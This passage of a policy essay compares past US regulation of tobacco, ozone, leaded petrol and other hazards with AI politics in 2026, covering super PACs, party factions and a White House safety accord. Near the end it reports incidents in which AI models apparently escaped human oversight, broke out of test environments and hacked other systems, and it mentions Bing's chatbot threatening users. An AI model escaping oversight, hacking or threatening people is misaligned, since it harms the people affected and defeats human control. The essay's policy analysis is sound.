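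Lawyers also got around the free-choice defence by suing on behalf of states, since the companies couldn't say that a state had chosen to smoke and accepted the risk. The companies had almost never paid damages to individual smokers. In 1994 Mississippi sued them for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The lawsuits also brought out the internal documents, which made the companies look dishonest and further cases easier to win. State attorneys general followed much the same route against Meta in 2026.

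The $206 billion settlement was spread over 25 years, or about $8 billion a year. It also restricted marketing, especially to young people. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the bill and the settlement worked partly as a tax. Legislators had their own reason to tax cigarettes, because the money paid for popular programmes. In 2009 Congress raised the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack to fund children's health insurance.

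Philip Morris split the industry by backing FDA regulation while its main rivals opposed it. Glantz and colleagues see commercial reasons for the decision. Limits on advertising and new products tend to preserve existing market shares, and Philip Morris had the largest. It had also begun an 11-year plan in 1996 to restore its reputation. A 1998 company paper proposed that the government take over informing smokers of the risks, which would help shift responsibility away from the manufacturer. *Tobacco Company Efforts* reports that even while the industry was fighting the FDA in court in 1999, an internal Philip Morris presentation described working with regulators as desirable.

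Philip Morris's support wasn't enough by itself, since the 2004 bill failed despite it. The 2009 Act passed after the presidency changed hands, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the administration's position matters a lot. It's hard to know whether a stronger bill could have passed without Philip Morris. Glantz and colleagues think supporters should have asked for more after the 2008 election, because they had negotiated the terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. The Act got 79 Senate votes, so supporters may have been able to lose some and still reach 60.

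DuPont and Philip Morris both expected regulation to help them against competitors, but DuPont had another product to sell and Philip Morris mostly didn't. The ozone rules could therefore end CFC production, while the 2009 tobacco law kept cigarettes on sale. It bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring zero nicotine in them.

### How much authority does the FDA have in 2026?

The FDA can set standards for what goes into cigarettes, restrict how companies market them and review new products before they go on sale. The 2009 Act also gave states back some of the power over advertising they had lost in 1965, but bars them from setting most product standards.

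Using these powers has taken a long time. Congress ordered large picture warnings on cigarette packets in 2009. The FDA chose nine images in 2011, and an appeals court struck them down the next year on free speech grounds. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* describes how the FDA issued 11 new warnings in 2020 and tobacco companies repeatedly delayed them in court. In August 2026 another appeals court left the rule on hold because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding two warnings, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. American packets still carry only written warnings from the 1980s.

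The FDA loosened its rules on newer products in May 2026, when it said it would let companies sell some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before it had finished reviewing them. *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some of the agency's enforcement officials learned of the change the night before. Health groups sued the FDA in July (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA*, 2026).

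Subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds and of Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, want a court to overturn the FDA's rule for reviewing vapes. They argue that the agency's reviews take years longer than the law allows while illegal Chinese products flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). In September, the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace the rule. The agency still has to apply the standard Congress wrote in 2009, and the filibuster now protects that law from repeal, but an administration can choose not to enforce it strictly.

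### Would tobacco have counted as a failure in 1995?

By 1995, adult smoking in the US had already fallen to about 25%, many cities had restricted smoking in public places, and the first state lawsuits against tobacco companies were under way. Tobacco would still have been a natural example for anyone arguing that the US can't regulate a powerful industry. Congress had passed a weak label law and an advertising ban that the companies could tolerate, and smokers who sued almost always lost.

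If a forecaster had predicted every ten years, starting in 1965, that Congress would not give the FDA authority over cigarettes within the next decade, the prediction would have been right the first four times and wrong in 2005. Past failures were a good guide to the next decade until conditions changed, but a poor guide to whether regulation would ever come.

By the same reasoning, guns and privacy have no comprehensive federal rule so far, and nobody can yet know whether that will change. A general privacy law has been stalled for 26 years, and in 1990 tobacco was also 26 years past the Surgeon General's report. But tobacco is only one case, and we remember it partly because it was eventually regulated, so it doesn't show that every stalled issue will be.

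Tobacco's history suggests looking at what is happening outside Congress. As with tobacco, many states have acted on privacy without Congress. Some states have tightened gun laws while others have loosened them, and the Supreme Court has limited what states can do. Tobacco's late success is therefore a better reason to expect a federal privacy law than strict federal gun control.

All five conditions changed between the first federal law and the 2009 Act, most of them in favour of regulation.

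| Condition | Tobacco in 1965 | Tobacco in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | A few large companies acting together | The largest company backed regulation and its main rivals opposed it |
| Party division | Region mattered more than party, with tobacco states defending the industry | Moderate, with most opposition from Republicans |
| Visible and traceable harm | Deaths came decades after people started smoking, and the companies disputed the cause | Undisputed, extended to non-smokers, and documented in the companies' own files |
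| Compliance costs and substitutes | High for strict rules, since the companies had no equivalent product | Still high for a ban, but modest for the rules Congress chose |
| Other routes to a rule | Federal law blocked state advertising rules, and courts favoured the companies | Local smoking bans, state taxes and lawsuits had all worked |

Campaigners and lawyers caused some of these changes, so forecasters can't treat the conditions as fixed. But the changes took more than 40 years. A forecast that AI politics will follow the same course as tobacco politics needs a timescale, because a rule that arrives in 2060 would do little about risks that people expect within a decade.

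### What tobacco is used to argue about AI

AI policy papers mostly cite tobacco in arguments over whether governments should wait for better evidence before passing strict AI laws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries have often used demands for more evidence to avoid regulation. It calls this method the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and finds it in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. The paper prints three unlabelled quotations urging caution and asks readers to guess the subject of each. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill.

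The similar wording proves less than it seems to, because people with honest doubts and people paid to spread doubt can say the same thing. By 1965 the evidence against cigarettes was strong, so the doctor was wrong to call for delay. But someone who says that nobody has yet shown AI can cause mass casualties may be describing the evidence accurately.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or publish risk assessments. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.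 Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should find this hard to reject, unless the cost of the reporting is high. Casper and colleagues think it's low, since the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work.

S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later turned against the industry's campaign, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." That is a fair description of what his company had been doing, but it is too strong as a general rule, because governments that never asked for proof would regulate many harmless products.

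The California report uses tobacco to argue for disclosure by AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in 2024, the month he vetoed the bill opposed in the quiz's letter. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argue that cigarette companies knew more about the risks than anyone else, and that their secrecy harmed smokers' health and eventually cost the companies billions of dollars. AI developers likewise know the most about their own models. The report recommends that they disclose more about risks and safety practices, and that independent evaluators check their claims, because an industry can distort the evidence it releases, as tobacco companies did.

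In comparing AI with tobacco, Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives, and they note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. They also point out that a country can largely regulate its own cigarette market, whereas computing technologies cross borders, and that a person can avoid smoking but can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

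AI could be easier to regulate than tobacco because many of the harms people fear from it, such as cyberattacks or lost jobs, would fall on people who never used it. Researchers had to study second-hand smoke before they could show that cigarettes harmed people who hadn't chosen to smoke. However, the case for AI's benefits is much stronger. Legislators who defended cigarettes could point to little except jobs, tax revenue and free choice, while AI companies can promise new medicines and economic growth.

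The parallel with the tobacco industry's secret research is only partial. Much of the California report's evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from documents that AI companies published voluntarily, including OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. No cigarette company volunteered anything comparable in the 1960s. But AI companies choose what to publish, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never released a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

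AI companies may also leave fewer written records of what they know about risks. The tobacco lawsuits succeeded partly because executives had written down what they knew, and lawyers now advise companies against doing that. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could be used against the company in court. Without a rule requiring developers to document risks, plaintiffs in a future lawsuit might find much less evidence than the states found in the tobacco files.

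The 1965 cigarette label is the strongest reason for caution about disclosure, because it was a disclosure rule. It gave smokers little information, overrode stronger state efforts and provided the companies with a defence in court. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the label for the first two effects, but they also suggest that AI developers who disclose their safety practices could face fewer lawsuits. Fewer lawsuits could be a fair reward for openness if outsiders verify the disclosures. But if nobody verifies them and Congress also overrides state AI laws, a disclosure rule could protect AI companies much as the label protected cigarette makers.

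## What separates the cases where regulation came from those where it did not?

For each of the five cases, the table shows whether each of the five conditions worked for or against a strong federal rule. The scores are for 1987 for ozone, 2009 for tobacco and December 2026 for the rest.

| | Guns | Privacy | Social media | Ozone | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | Against | Mixed | Against | For | For |
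| Party division | Against | Against | Mixed | For | Mixed |
| Visible and traceable harm | Mixed | Against | Mixed | For | For |
| Compliance costs and substitutes | Mixed | Mixed | Against | For | Mixed |
| Other routes to a rule | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | For | For |
| Federal outcome | Narrow laws | Laws for some kinds of data | Narrow laws | Production almost ended | FDA authority, with cigarettes still on sale |
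| Years taken | 13 so far, since the Senate rejected wider background checks | 26 so far, since the FTC asked for a law | 4 so far, since the first KOSA bill | 4 to the first rule, 21 to the end of most production | 15 to the first warning label, 59 to FDA authority |
| Who acted | States, and occasionally Congress | States and the FTC | Juries and state attorneys general | Agencies, the Senate (on the treaty) and Congress | States, cities and courts, then Congress |

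Industry opposition can't explain why the outcomes differ. DuPont, the cigarette companies, the gun makers and Meta all fought limits on their products, but only DuPont and the cigarette companies ended up facing strong rules.

A change of position by the largest company fits the outcomes better, since DuPont and Philip Morris both came to accept regulation. But business groups also want a federal privacy law and don't have one. The difference seems to be that DuPont and Philip Morris accepted terms that supporters of regulation could also vote for. That explanation is nearly circular, since a bill passes when enough people agree on it.

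The other conditions match the outcomes less well. Substitutes helped with ozone, but cigarettes were regulated even though the companies had no equivalent product to sell. Party division was lower for ozone than for guns, yet the 2022 privacy bill and KOSA each won a near-unanimous vote at one stage and still didn't become law. States or agencies could act in all five cases, but the effects differed. State lawsuits weakened the cigarette companies before Congress acted, while the 23 state privacy laws give those states something to defend against a federal law.

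### Why five famous cases can't settle the question

People cite guns, privacy and social media because they are well-known failures to regulate, and ozone and tobacco because they are well-known successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how choosing cases by their outcomes can mislead researchers. Several scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They noticed that these governments all tightly controlled workers and trade unions, and concluded that this control helped the economies grow.

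Geddes, a political scientist, scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Earlier studies had left out many slow-growing countries that also repressed their workers.

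Comparing successes with failures, as the table does, is better than studying successes alone, but Geddes gives such comparisons less weight than a test on randomly chosen cases. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military threats, and had compared them with a few countries that had no revolution. Geddes tested the idea on Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions without such a defeat, and only one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory. Geddes didn't think this disproved it, but the link between threat and revolution looked much weaker.

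A study's end date can also mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when prices had steadied, and suggested that the country would bring inflation under control. Figures up to 1972 showed no sign of that. A study of tobacco regulation that ended in 1995 would have been too pessimistic about the prospects for regulation, and a study of social media that ends in 2026 might be too.

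Choosing five cases at random wouldn't help much, because very small random samples cause serious problems of their own, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. Researchers also have to decide what the cases should represent. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney note that disputes over selection bias often stall over disagreement about the right frame of comparison. For example, guns might belong in a study of every issue before Congress but not in a study of new technologies.

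Even if the five cases were representative, too many explanations would fit them. For example, both successes involved products that can lead to cancer, and none of the failures did. If a coin flip decided whether each case had some feature, the chance that both successes had it and none of the failures did, or the reverse, would be 2 in 32, or about 6%. Someone who looked at ten such unrelated features would have a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

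### Six more rules

The six cases below all ended in binding rules. If a strong rule came without one of the conditions, the US doesn't need that condition to regulate. But these cases can't show which conditions are enough to produce a rule.

In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill on drug prices and testing, which a committee had just weakened. By October Congress had unanimously passed a tougher version, though Kefauver lost most of his proposals on prices. Drug companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The new requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which the FDA had stopped under the existing safety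 rules.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising Enron than from checking its accounts. Accounting firms had for years resisted limits on advising companies they audited, and in April 2002 the House passed a mild bill. In June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate had passed 99 to 0. The act created a new regulator for auditors and barred them from selling many other services to companies they audit.

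After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences and ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. It already had authority over reactors, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. But the accident probably contributed less to the industry's decline than people often assume, because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

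Leaded petrol took much longer to regulate. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead from car exhausts would threaten public health. In 1924 about a dozen workers making the lead additive died of lead poisoning. Newspapers covered the deaths and New York banned leaded petrol, but after a one-day federal hearing in 1925 the product spread across the country. For decades, almost all the research on it came from the industry.

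The Environmental Protection Agency began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, under the 1970 Clean Air Act. By then General Motors, which had helped create the leaded petrol business, had sold its share. Carmakers needed unleaded fuel because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were about to fit to new cars. The final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

By the mid-1970s, American scientists had reported that rain in the Northeast was unusually acidic and had linked it to burning fossil fuels. In the 1980s the Reagan administration called for more research. Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, represented West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal, and helped block a law. In 1989 George H.W. Bush, who wanted a law, became president, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced Byrd as leader. The acid rain programme that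 Congress passed in 1990 capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at about half its 1980 level. Companies that could cut pollution cheaply could sell permits to those that couldn't, and producers of low-sulphur coal in the West could expect to gain customers. The Senate approved the final bill by 89 to 10, though no disaster had prompted it.

The 2016 reform of chemical safety law also came without a disaster. The original 1976 law was so hard to use that a court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, and the agency then largely gave up trying to ban chemicals under it. Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced the first of several reform bills in 2005. Chemical companies came to support a new law as states passed their own restrictions and customers lost confidence in the companies' products. The House passed the reform 403 to 12, when Republicans controlled Congress and the president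 was a Democrat.

The chemicals bill raised the same dispute that has blocked a federal privacy law, over whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Negotiators let states keep their existing restrictions but generally stopped them from adding new ones on a chemical once the EPA had ruled on it. Privacy negotiators could copy this, but it would be harder because a general privacy law covers most uses of personal data at once, while a chemicals law can divide authority one substance at a time.

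| Case | Sudden event that prompted the rule | Position of the industry | Time to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug testing, 1962 | Thalidomide | Opposed | 3 months from the news report |
| Nuclear safety, 1979 | Three Mile Island | Partly cooperative | Under a year |
| Accounting, 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Accountants opposed | 8 months from Enron's bankruptcy |
| Leaded petrol, 1973 | None | Carmakers needed unleaded fuel | 48 years from the 1925 hearing |
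| Acid rain, 1990 | None | Low-sulphur coal producers stood to gain | About 16 years from the early studies |
| Chemical safety, 2016 | None | Chemical companies supported reform | 11 years from the first reform bill |

The six cases suggest two routes to a strong rule. A sudden event can bring one within months even if the industry objects. Without such an event, the rule takes a decade or more and comes when part of the industry wants it or can tolerate it. Ozone and tobacco mostly followed the slower route, though the discovery of the ozone hole sped up the response. This pattern comes from cases with known outcomes, so it needs testing on others.

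Rules that come by either route can weaken later. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes two recent examples. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even a small dose of radiation adds some cancer risk. The EPA has proposed weaker methods for judging chemicals under the law that Congress reformed in 2016.

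### When a disaster brings no law

People have long linked new regulation to disasters. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists nineteenth-century examples, including mining accidents that prompted workplace safety rules and railway accidents that prompted mandatory safety equipment. But lists like this include only the accidents that led to new rules. The deaths at the leaded petrol plants in 1924 were a visible disaster with an obvious cause, yet no lasting federal limit followed for almost 50 years.

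Two oil spills show how differently Congress can respond to similar events. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about overriding state laws. Within 17 months of the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made tanker owners pay more, required double hulls, and left the state laws in place. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The House passed a drilling safety bill by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department tightened its own rules, and a 2012 law mainly decided how to spend the fines.

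People could trace both the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 and the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 to a particular company, so that doesn't explain why Congress responded differently. The parties were further apart in 2010, and the Interior Department could act on its own, which may have taken some pressure off Congress. Either could explain the difference, and so could the years of discussion before 1989 about a compromise on tanker spills.

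The kind of disaster also matters. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In lecture slides, Birkland names several earthquakes that triggered policy change but only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, notes that the same event can bring opposite reactions, as the Fukushima nuclear accident did. A disaster's features therefore can't fully determine how governments respond.

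In the widest test, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) found no link between disasters and reform across 85 countries (*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*). They compared how frequent and severe each country's natural disasters were in 2007–2011, relative to its own long-run average, with how much its policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015. Most countries reported some progress, but those hit unusually hard improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

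This evidence is a limited guide to regulation because governments scored their own progress, and floods and storms rarely have a company to blame. The result is also an average, so a few disasters may still have changed a great deal. But both this result and the study of mass shootings and state gun laws give good reason to doubt that a disaster usually brings reform.

### How long do governments take to act on warnings?

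The best-known study of delay is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). For each of 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and radiation, experts identified the first credible warning and what governments did about it. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was certainly "many years or decades", and in some cases more than a century. The agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. In 2024, 126 years later, the US EPA banned the last type still in use there.

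The preface offers two explanations. First, the burden of preventing harm usually falls immediately on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread more widely, much as Olson's theory would predict. Second, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added hazards including leaded petrol and second-hand smoke. The editor and editorial team chose its topics with advice from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health experts. Most of the cases are "false negatives", in which nobody took preventive action despite warnings.

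The study probably overstates the usual delay, because problems that regulators fix quickly rarely become case studies. Experts also identified the first credible warnings with hindsight, when they already knew which ones had been right. The 2013 volume partly addressed this by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and concluded that real false alarms were rare. But that analysis doesn't show how many true warnings governments acted on promptly.

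According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action, all of it in Europe. The chapter lists opposition from powerful companies first among the barriers to such action. In virtually every case, companies thought it would be profitable to keep using the harmful product. That helps explain why action is slow in general, but it was true of almost every case, so it can't explain why some moved faster than others.

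Regulators moved fairly quickly on DES (a drug given to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (used to make plastic) and the pesticide DBCP once there was strong evidence that they harmed people. Between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of low sperm counts for DBCP, were enough to prompt action. These injuries were so unusual that doctors or the victims themselves could connect them to one chemical. Companies could dispute the link between smoking and lung cancer much more easily because lung cancer has other causes.

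### Which conditions hold up?

Regulation came most reliably where someone other than Congress could make the rule. Agencies with existing authority limited lead in petrol, tightened nuclear safety and acted on vinyl chloride, and states did much of the regulating of tobacco and privacy. This condition better predicts whether the country will get a binding rule from any source than whether Congress will pass one. State laws helped bring chemical companies into negotiations in 2016, but they have made it harder for Congress to agree on a privacy law.

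A split or change of position in industry also explains regulation fairly well, though only for rules that came without a disaster. Part of the industry gained from regulation or accepted it in the cases of ozone, tobacco, leaded petrol, acid rain and chemicals. This wasn't enough for privacy, where companies wanted a weaker law than supporters of regulation would accept. A company's position depends on its interest in the particular product. DuPont supported limits on CFCs, but it had helped to launch leaded petrol, and the essay on forever chemicals reports that it suppressed evidence from the 1960s about the dangers of PFAS, another group of its chemicals.

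Harm that people can trace to a product seems to affect how soon regulation comes more than whether it comes. Thalidomide, Enron and Three Mile Island brought rules within a year, while chemical reform and acid rain controls took much longer but still passed. The evidence is moderate, because Deepwater Horizon also had an obvious culprit, yet Congress passed no safety law.

A new federal law nearly always needs support from both parties, mainly because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. That support is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because it can form within months. The lopsided final votes in 1962 and 2002 came after scandals had made opposition politically dangerous, and a forecaster would have seen much more resistance a few months earlier. A polarised Congress can also agree on a subject that doesn't divide the parties, as it did on the chemicals law.

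Cheap substitutes are the weakest of the five factors. They made it easier to limit CFCs, and low-sulphur coal made it cheaper to reduce acid rain. Ethanol could have replaced lead in petrol in the 1920s, but it made no difference for half a century because the companies selling lead expected to earn much less from ethanol. Substitutes seem to help mainly when they give a powerful company a reason to want regulation.

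The further cases also suggest that it matters whether a bill is ready when an opportunity comes, which is not one of the five conditions. Kefauver had a bill before the thalidomide story broke, the Senate had one on auditing before WorldCom's admission, and Congress had been working on oil spill bills for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Having a bill ready is not enough, since supporters of wider background checks had one after Sandy Hook and still fell six votes short.

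## Which of these cases does AI politics in the US most resemble?

AI regulation could mean protecting children from chatbots, making developers disclose the risks of their models, or limiting how powerful a model anyone may build. These rules would cost companies very different amounts and attract different supporters, so the politics of each may resemble a different past case. In 2026, Congress argued mostly about *frontier* models, the most advanced ones, which only a handful of companies build.

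### An industry that pays for both sides

In the 2026 elections, people who had made money from AI funded campaigns both for and against regulating it. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network opposing strict rules, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

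By November 6, super PACs favouring stronger AI rules had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those opposing them, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Olson's theory would not predict this, because it treats the public that benefits from regulation as the side without money. The side favouring regulation had more to spend because part of the AI industry funded it, along with unions and Democratic donors.

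The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The super PACs then mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

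Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other general election candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

These losses are weaker evidence than they seem. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. Most of the Republicans that Public First supported lost too. Leading the Future also has over $20 million left and says it is planning for 2028. Still, Callander used the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 spending as a warning about how quickly a new industry can gain power. In 2026 crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and White (2026) calculates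 in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

The companies have also asked for rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. DuPont and Philip Morris also asked for regulation, although Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to do so. Business groups have asked for a privacy law for years too, so the important question is which law a company would accept.

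In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it was much weaker than the main House bill and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong AI rules, and many safety advocates made the same criticism. A company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a bill that suits it, as the privacy record also suggests. So AI companies are more divided than gun makers, but their public calls for regulation don't yet amount to support for a strong law.

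### Do the parties disagree about AI?

In the best-known vote on AI regulation, on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision limiting state AI regulation from a budget bill. The version the House passed in May would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states would risk federal broadband money if they regulated AI. *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a release from the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, put the amount at risk at $42 billion. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind the children's online safety bill, briefly agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support before the vote.

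The vote shows that industry and the White House could not get even a simple majority for a ban on state AI regulation that offered no federal rules in exchange. Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the ban necessarily wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Disagreements within the parties may be as important as those between them. Gage divides AI politics into six factions, including a "Tech Right" that wants little regulation and "MAGA Populists", Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies. On some questions, populists in the two parties agree more with each other than with their own leaders. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes an alliance against AI between the left-wing senator and Trump's former strategist.

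Democrats disagree among themselves too. They won in November with many kinds of candidates and little consensus. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results before 2028 to divide the party. A similar split among Democrats stopped the 2022 privacy bill.

Voters care about AI more than they used to. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question combined the two subjects and voters could call any number of issues major. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

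Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters will do. In November, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The most committed voters seem to favour restrictions on data centres, whereas on guns they oppose them. They may not care as much about regulating frontier models, since someone who votes against a data centre nearby may have no opinion about how OpenAI tests its models.

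President Trump is the biggest source of uncertainty. His administration began by trying to remove obstacles to AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* connects that policy to the aim of winning a global AI race, particularly against China. After a roundtable with technology executives in September 2026, he chose a voluntary agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI accepted a four-point plan that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) writes that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

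Trump then put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for the plan, including hiring outside safety auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Voluntary pledges don't count as binding rules, but Trump has moved some distance from removing obstacles. He could use the accord as a reason to veto a bill, or sign one that requires companies to do what they have already promised.

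### Harms people can see and harms they expect

The harm to children is the easiest to see. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Courts still have to decide what a chatbot caused, as they do with social media. But chatbots keep a written record of conversations, so lawyers can quote the exact text a child received. Section 230 also probably protects AI companies less than social media platforms, because the chatbot itself produces the text.

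People can also see data centres being built, and many blame them for higher electricity bills, although bills rise for other reasons too. Job losses are harder to trace to AI. When a company that uses AI cuts staff, the cause could be AI, weak sales or an earlier hiring mistake. Many people worry about jobs, but each worker has little reason to campaign for any particular rule.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, had been almost entirely a forecast, but that began to change in 2026. A September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups cited incidents over the summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. The same month, OpenAI said that its models may have targeted government websites. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI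 Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her on models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

These incidents have an identifiable culprit, which the Three Mile Island comparison mainly required. But they have not killed large numbers of people, and the catastrophes that researchers fear most are still predictions. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He said this after the summer's incidents, so he presumably didn't consider them such a moment.

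At least one important legislator decided to support a federal bill without a disaster. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that she did so after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to LawAI. No one had yet shown that the model had done serious harm. Wentworth had doubted that demonstrations of what a model can do would persuade governments to act. One member of Congress is a small counterexample, but Trahan became a lead author of the main House bill.

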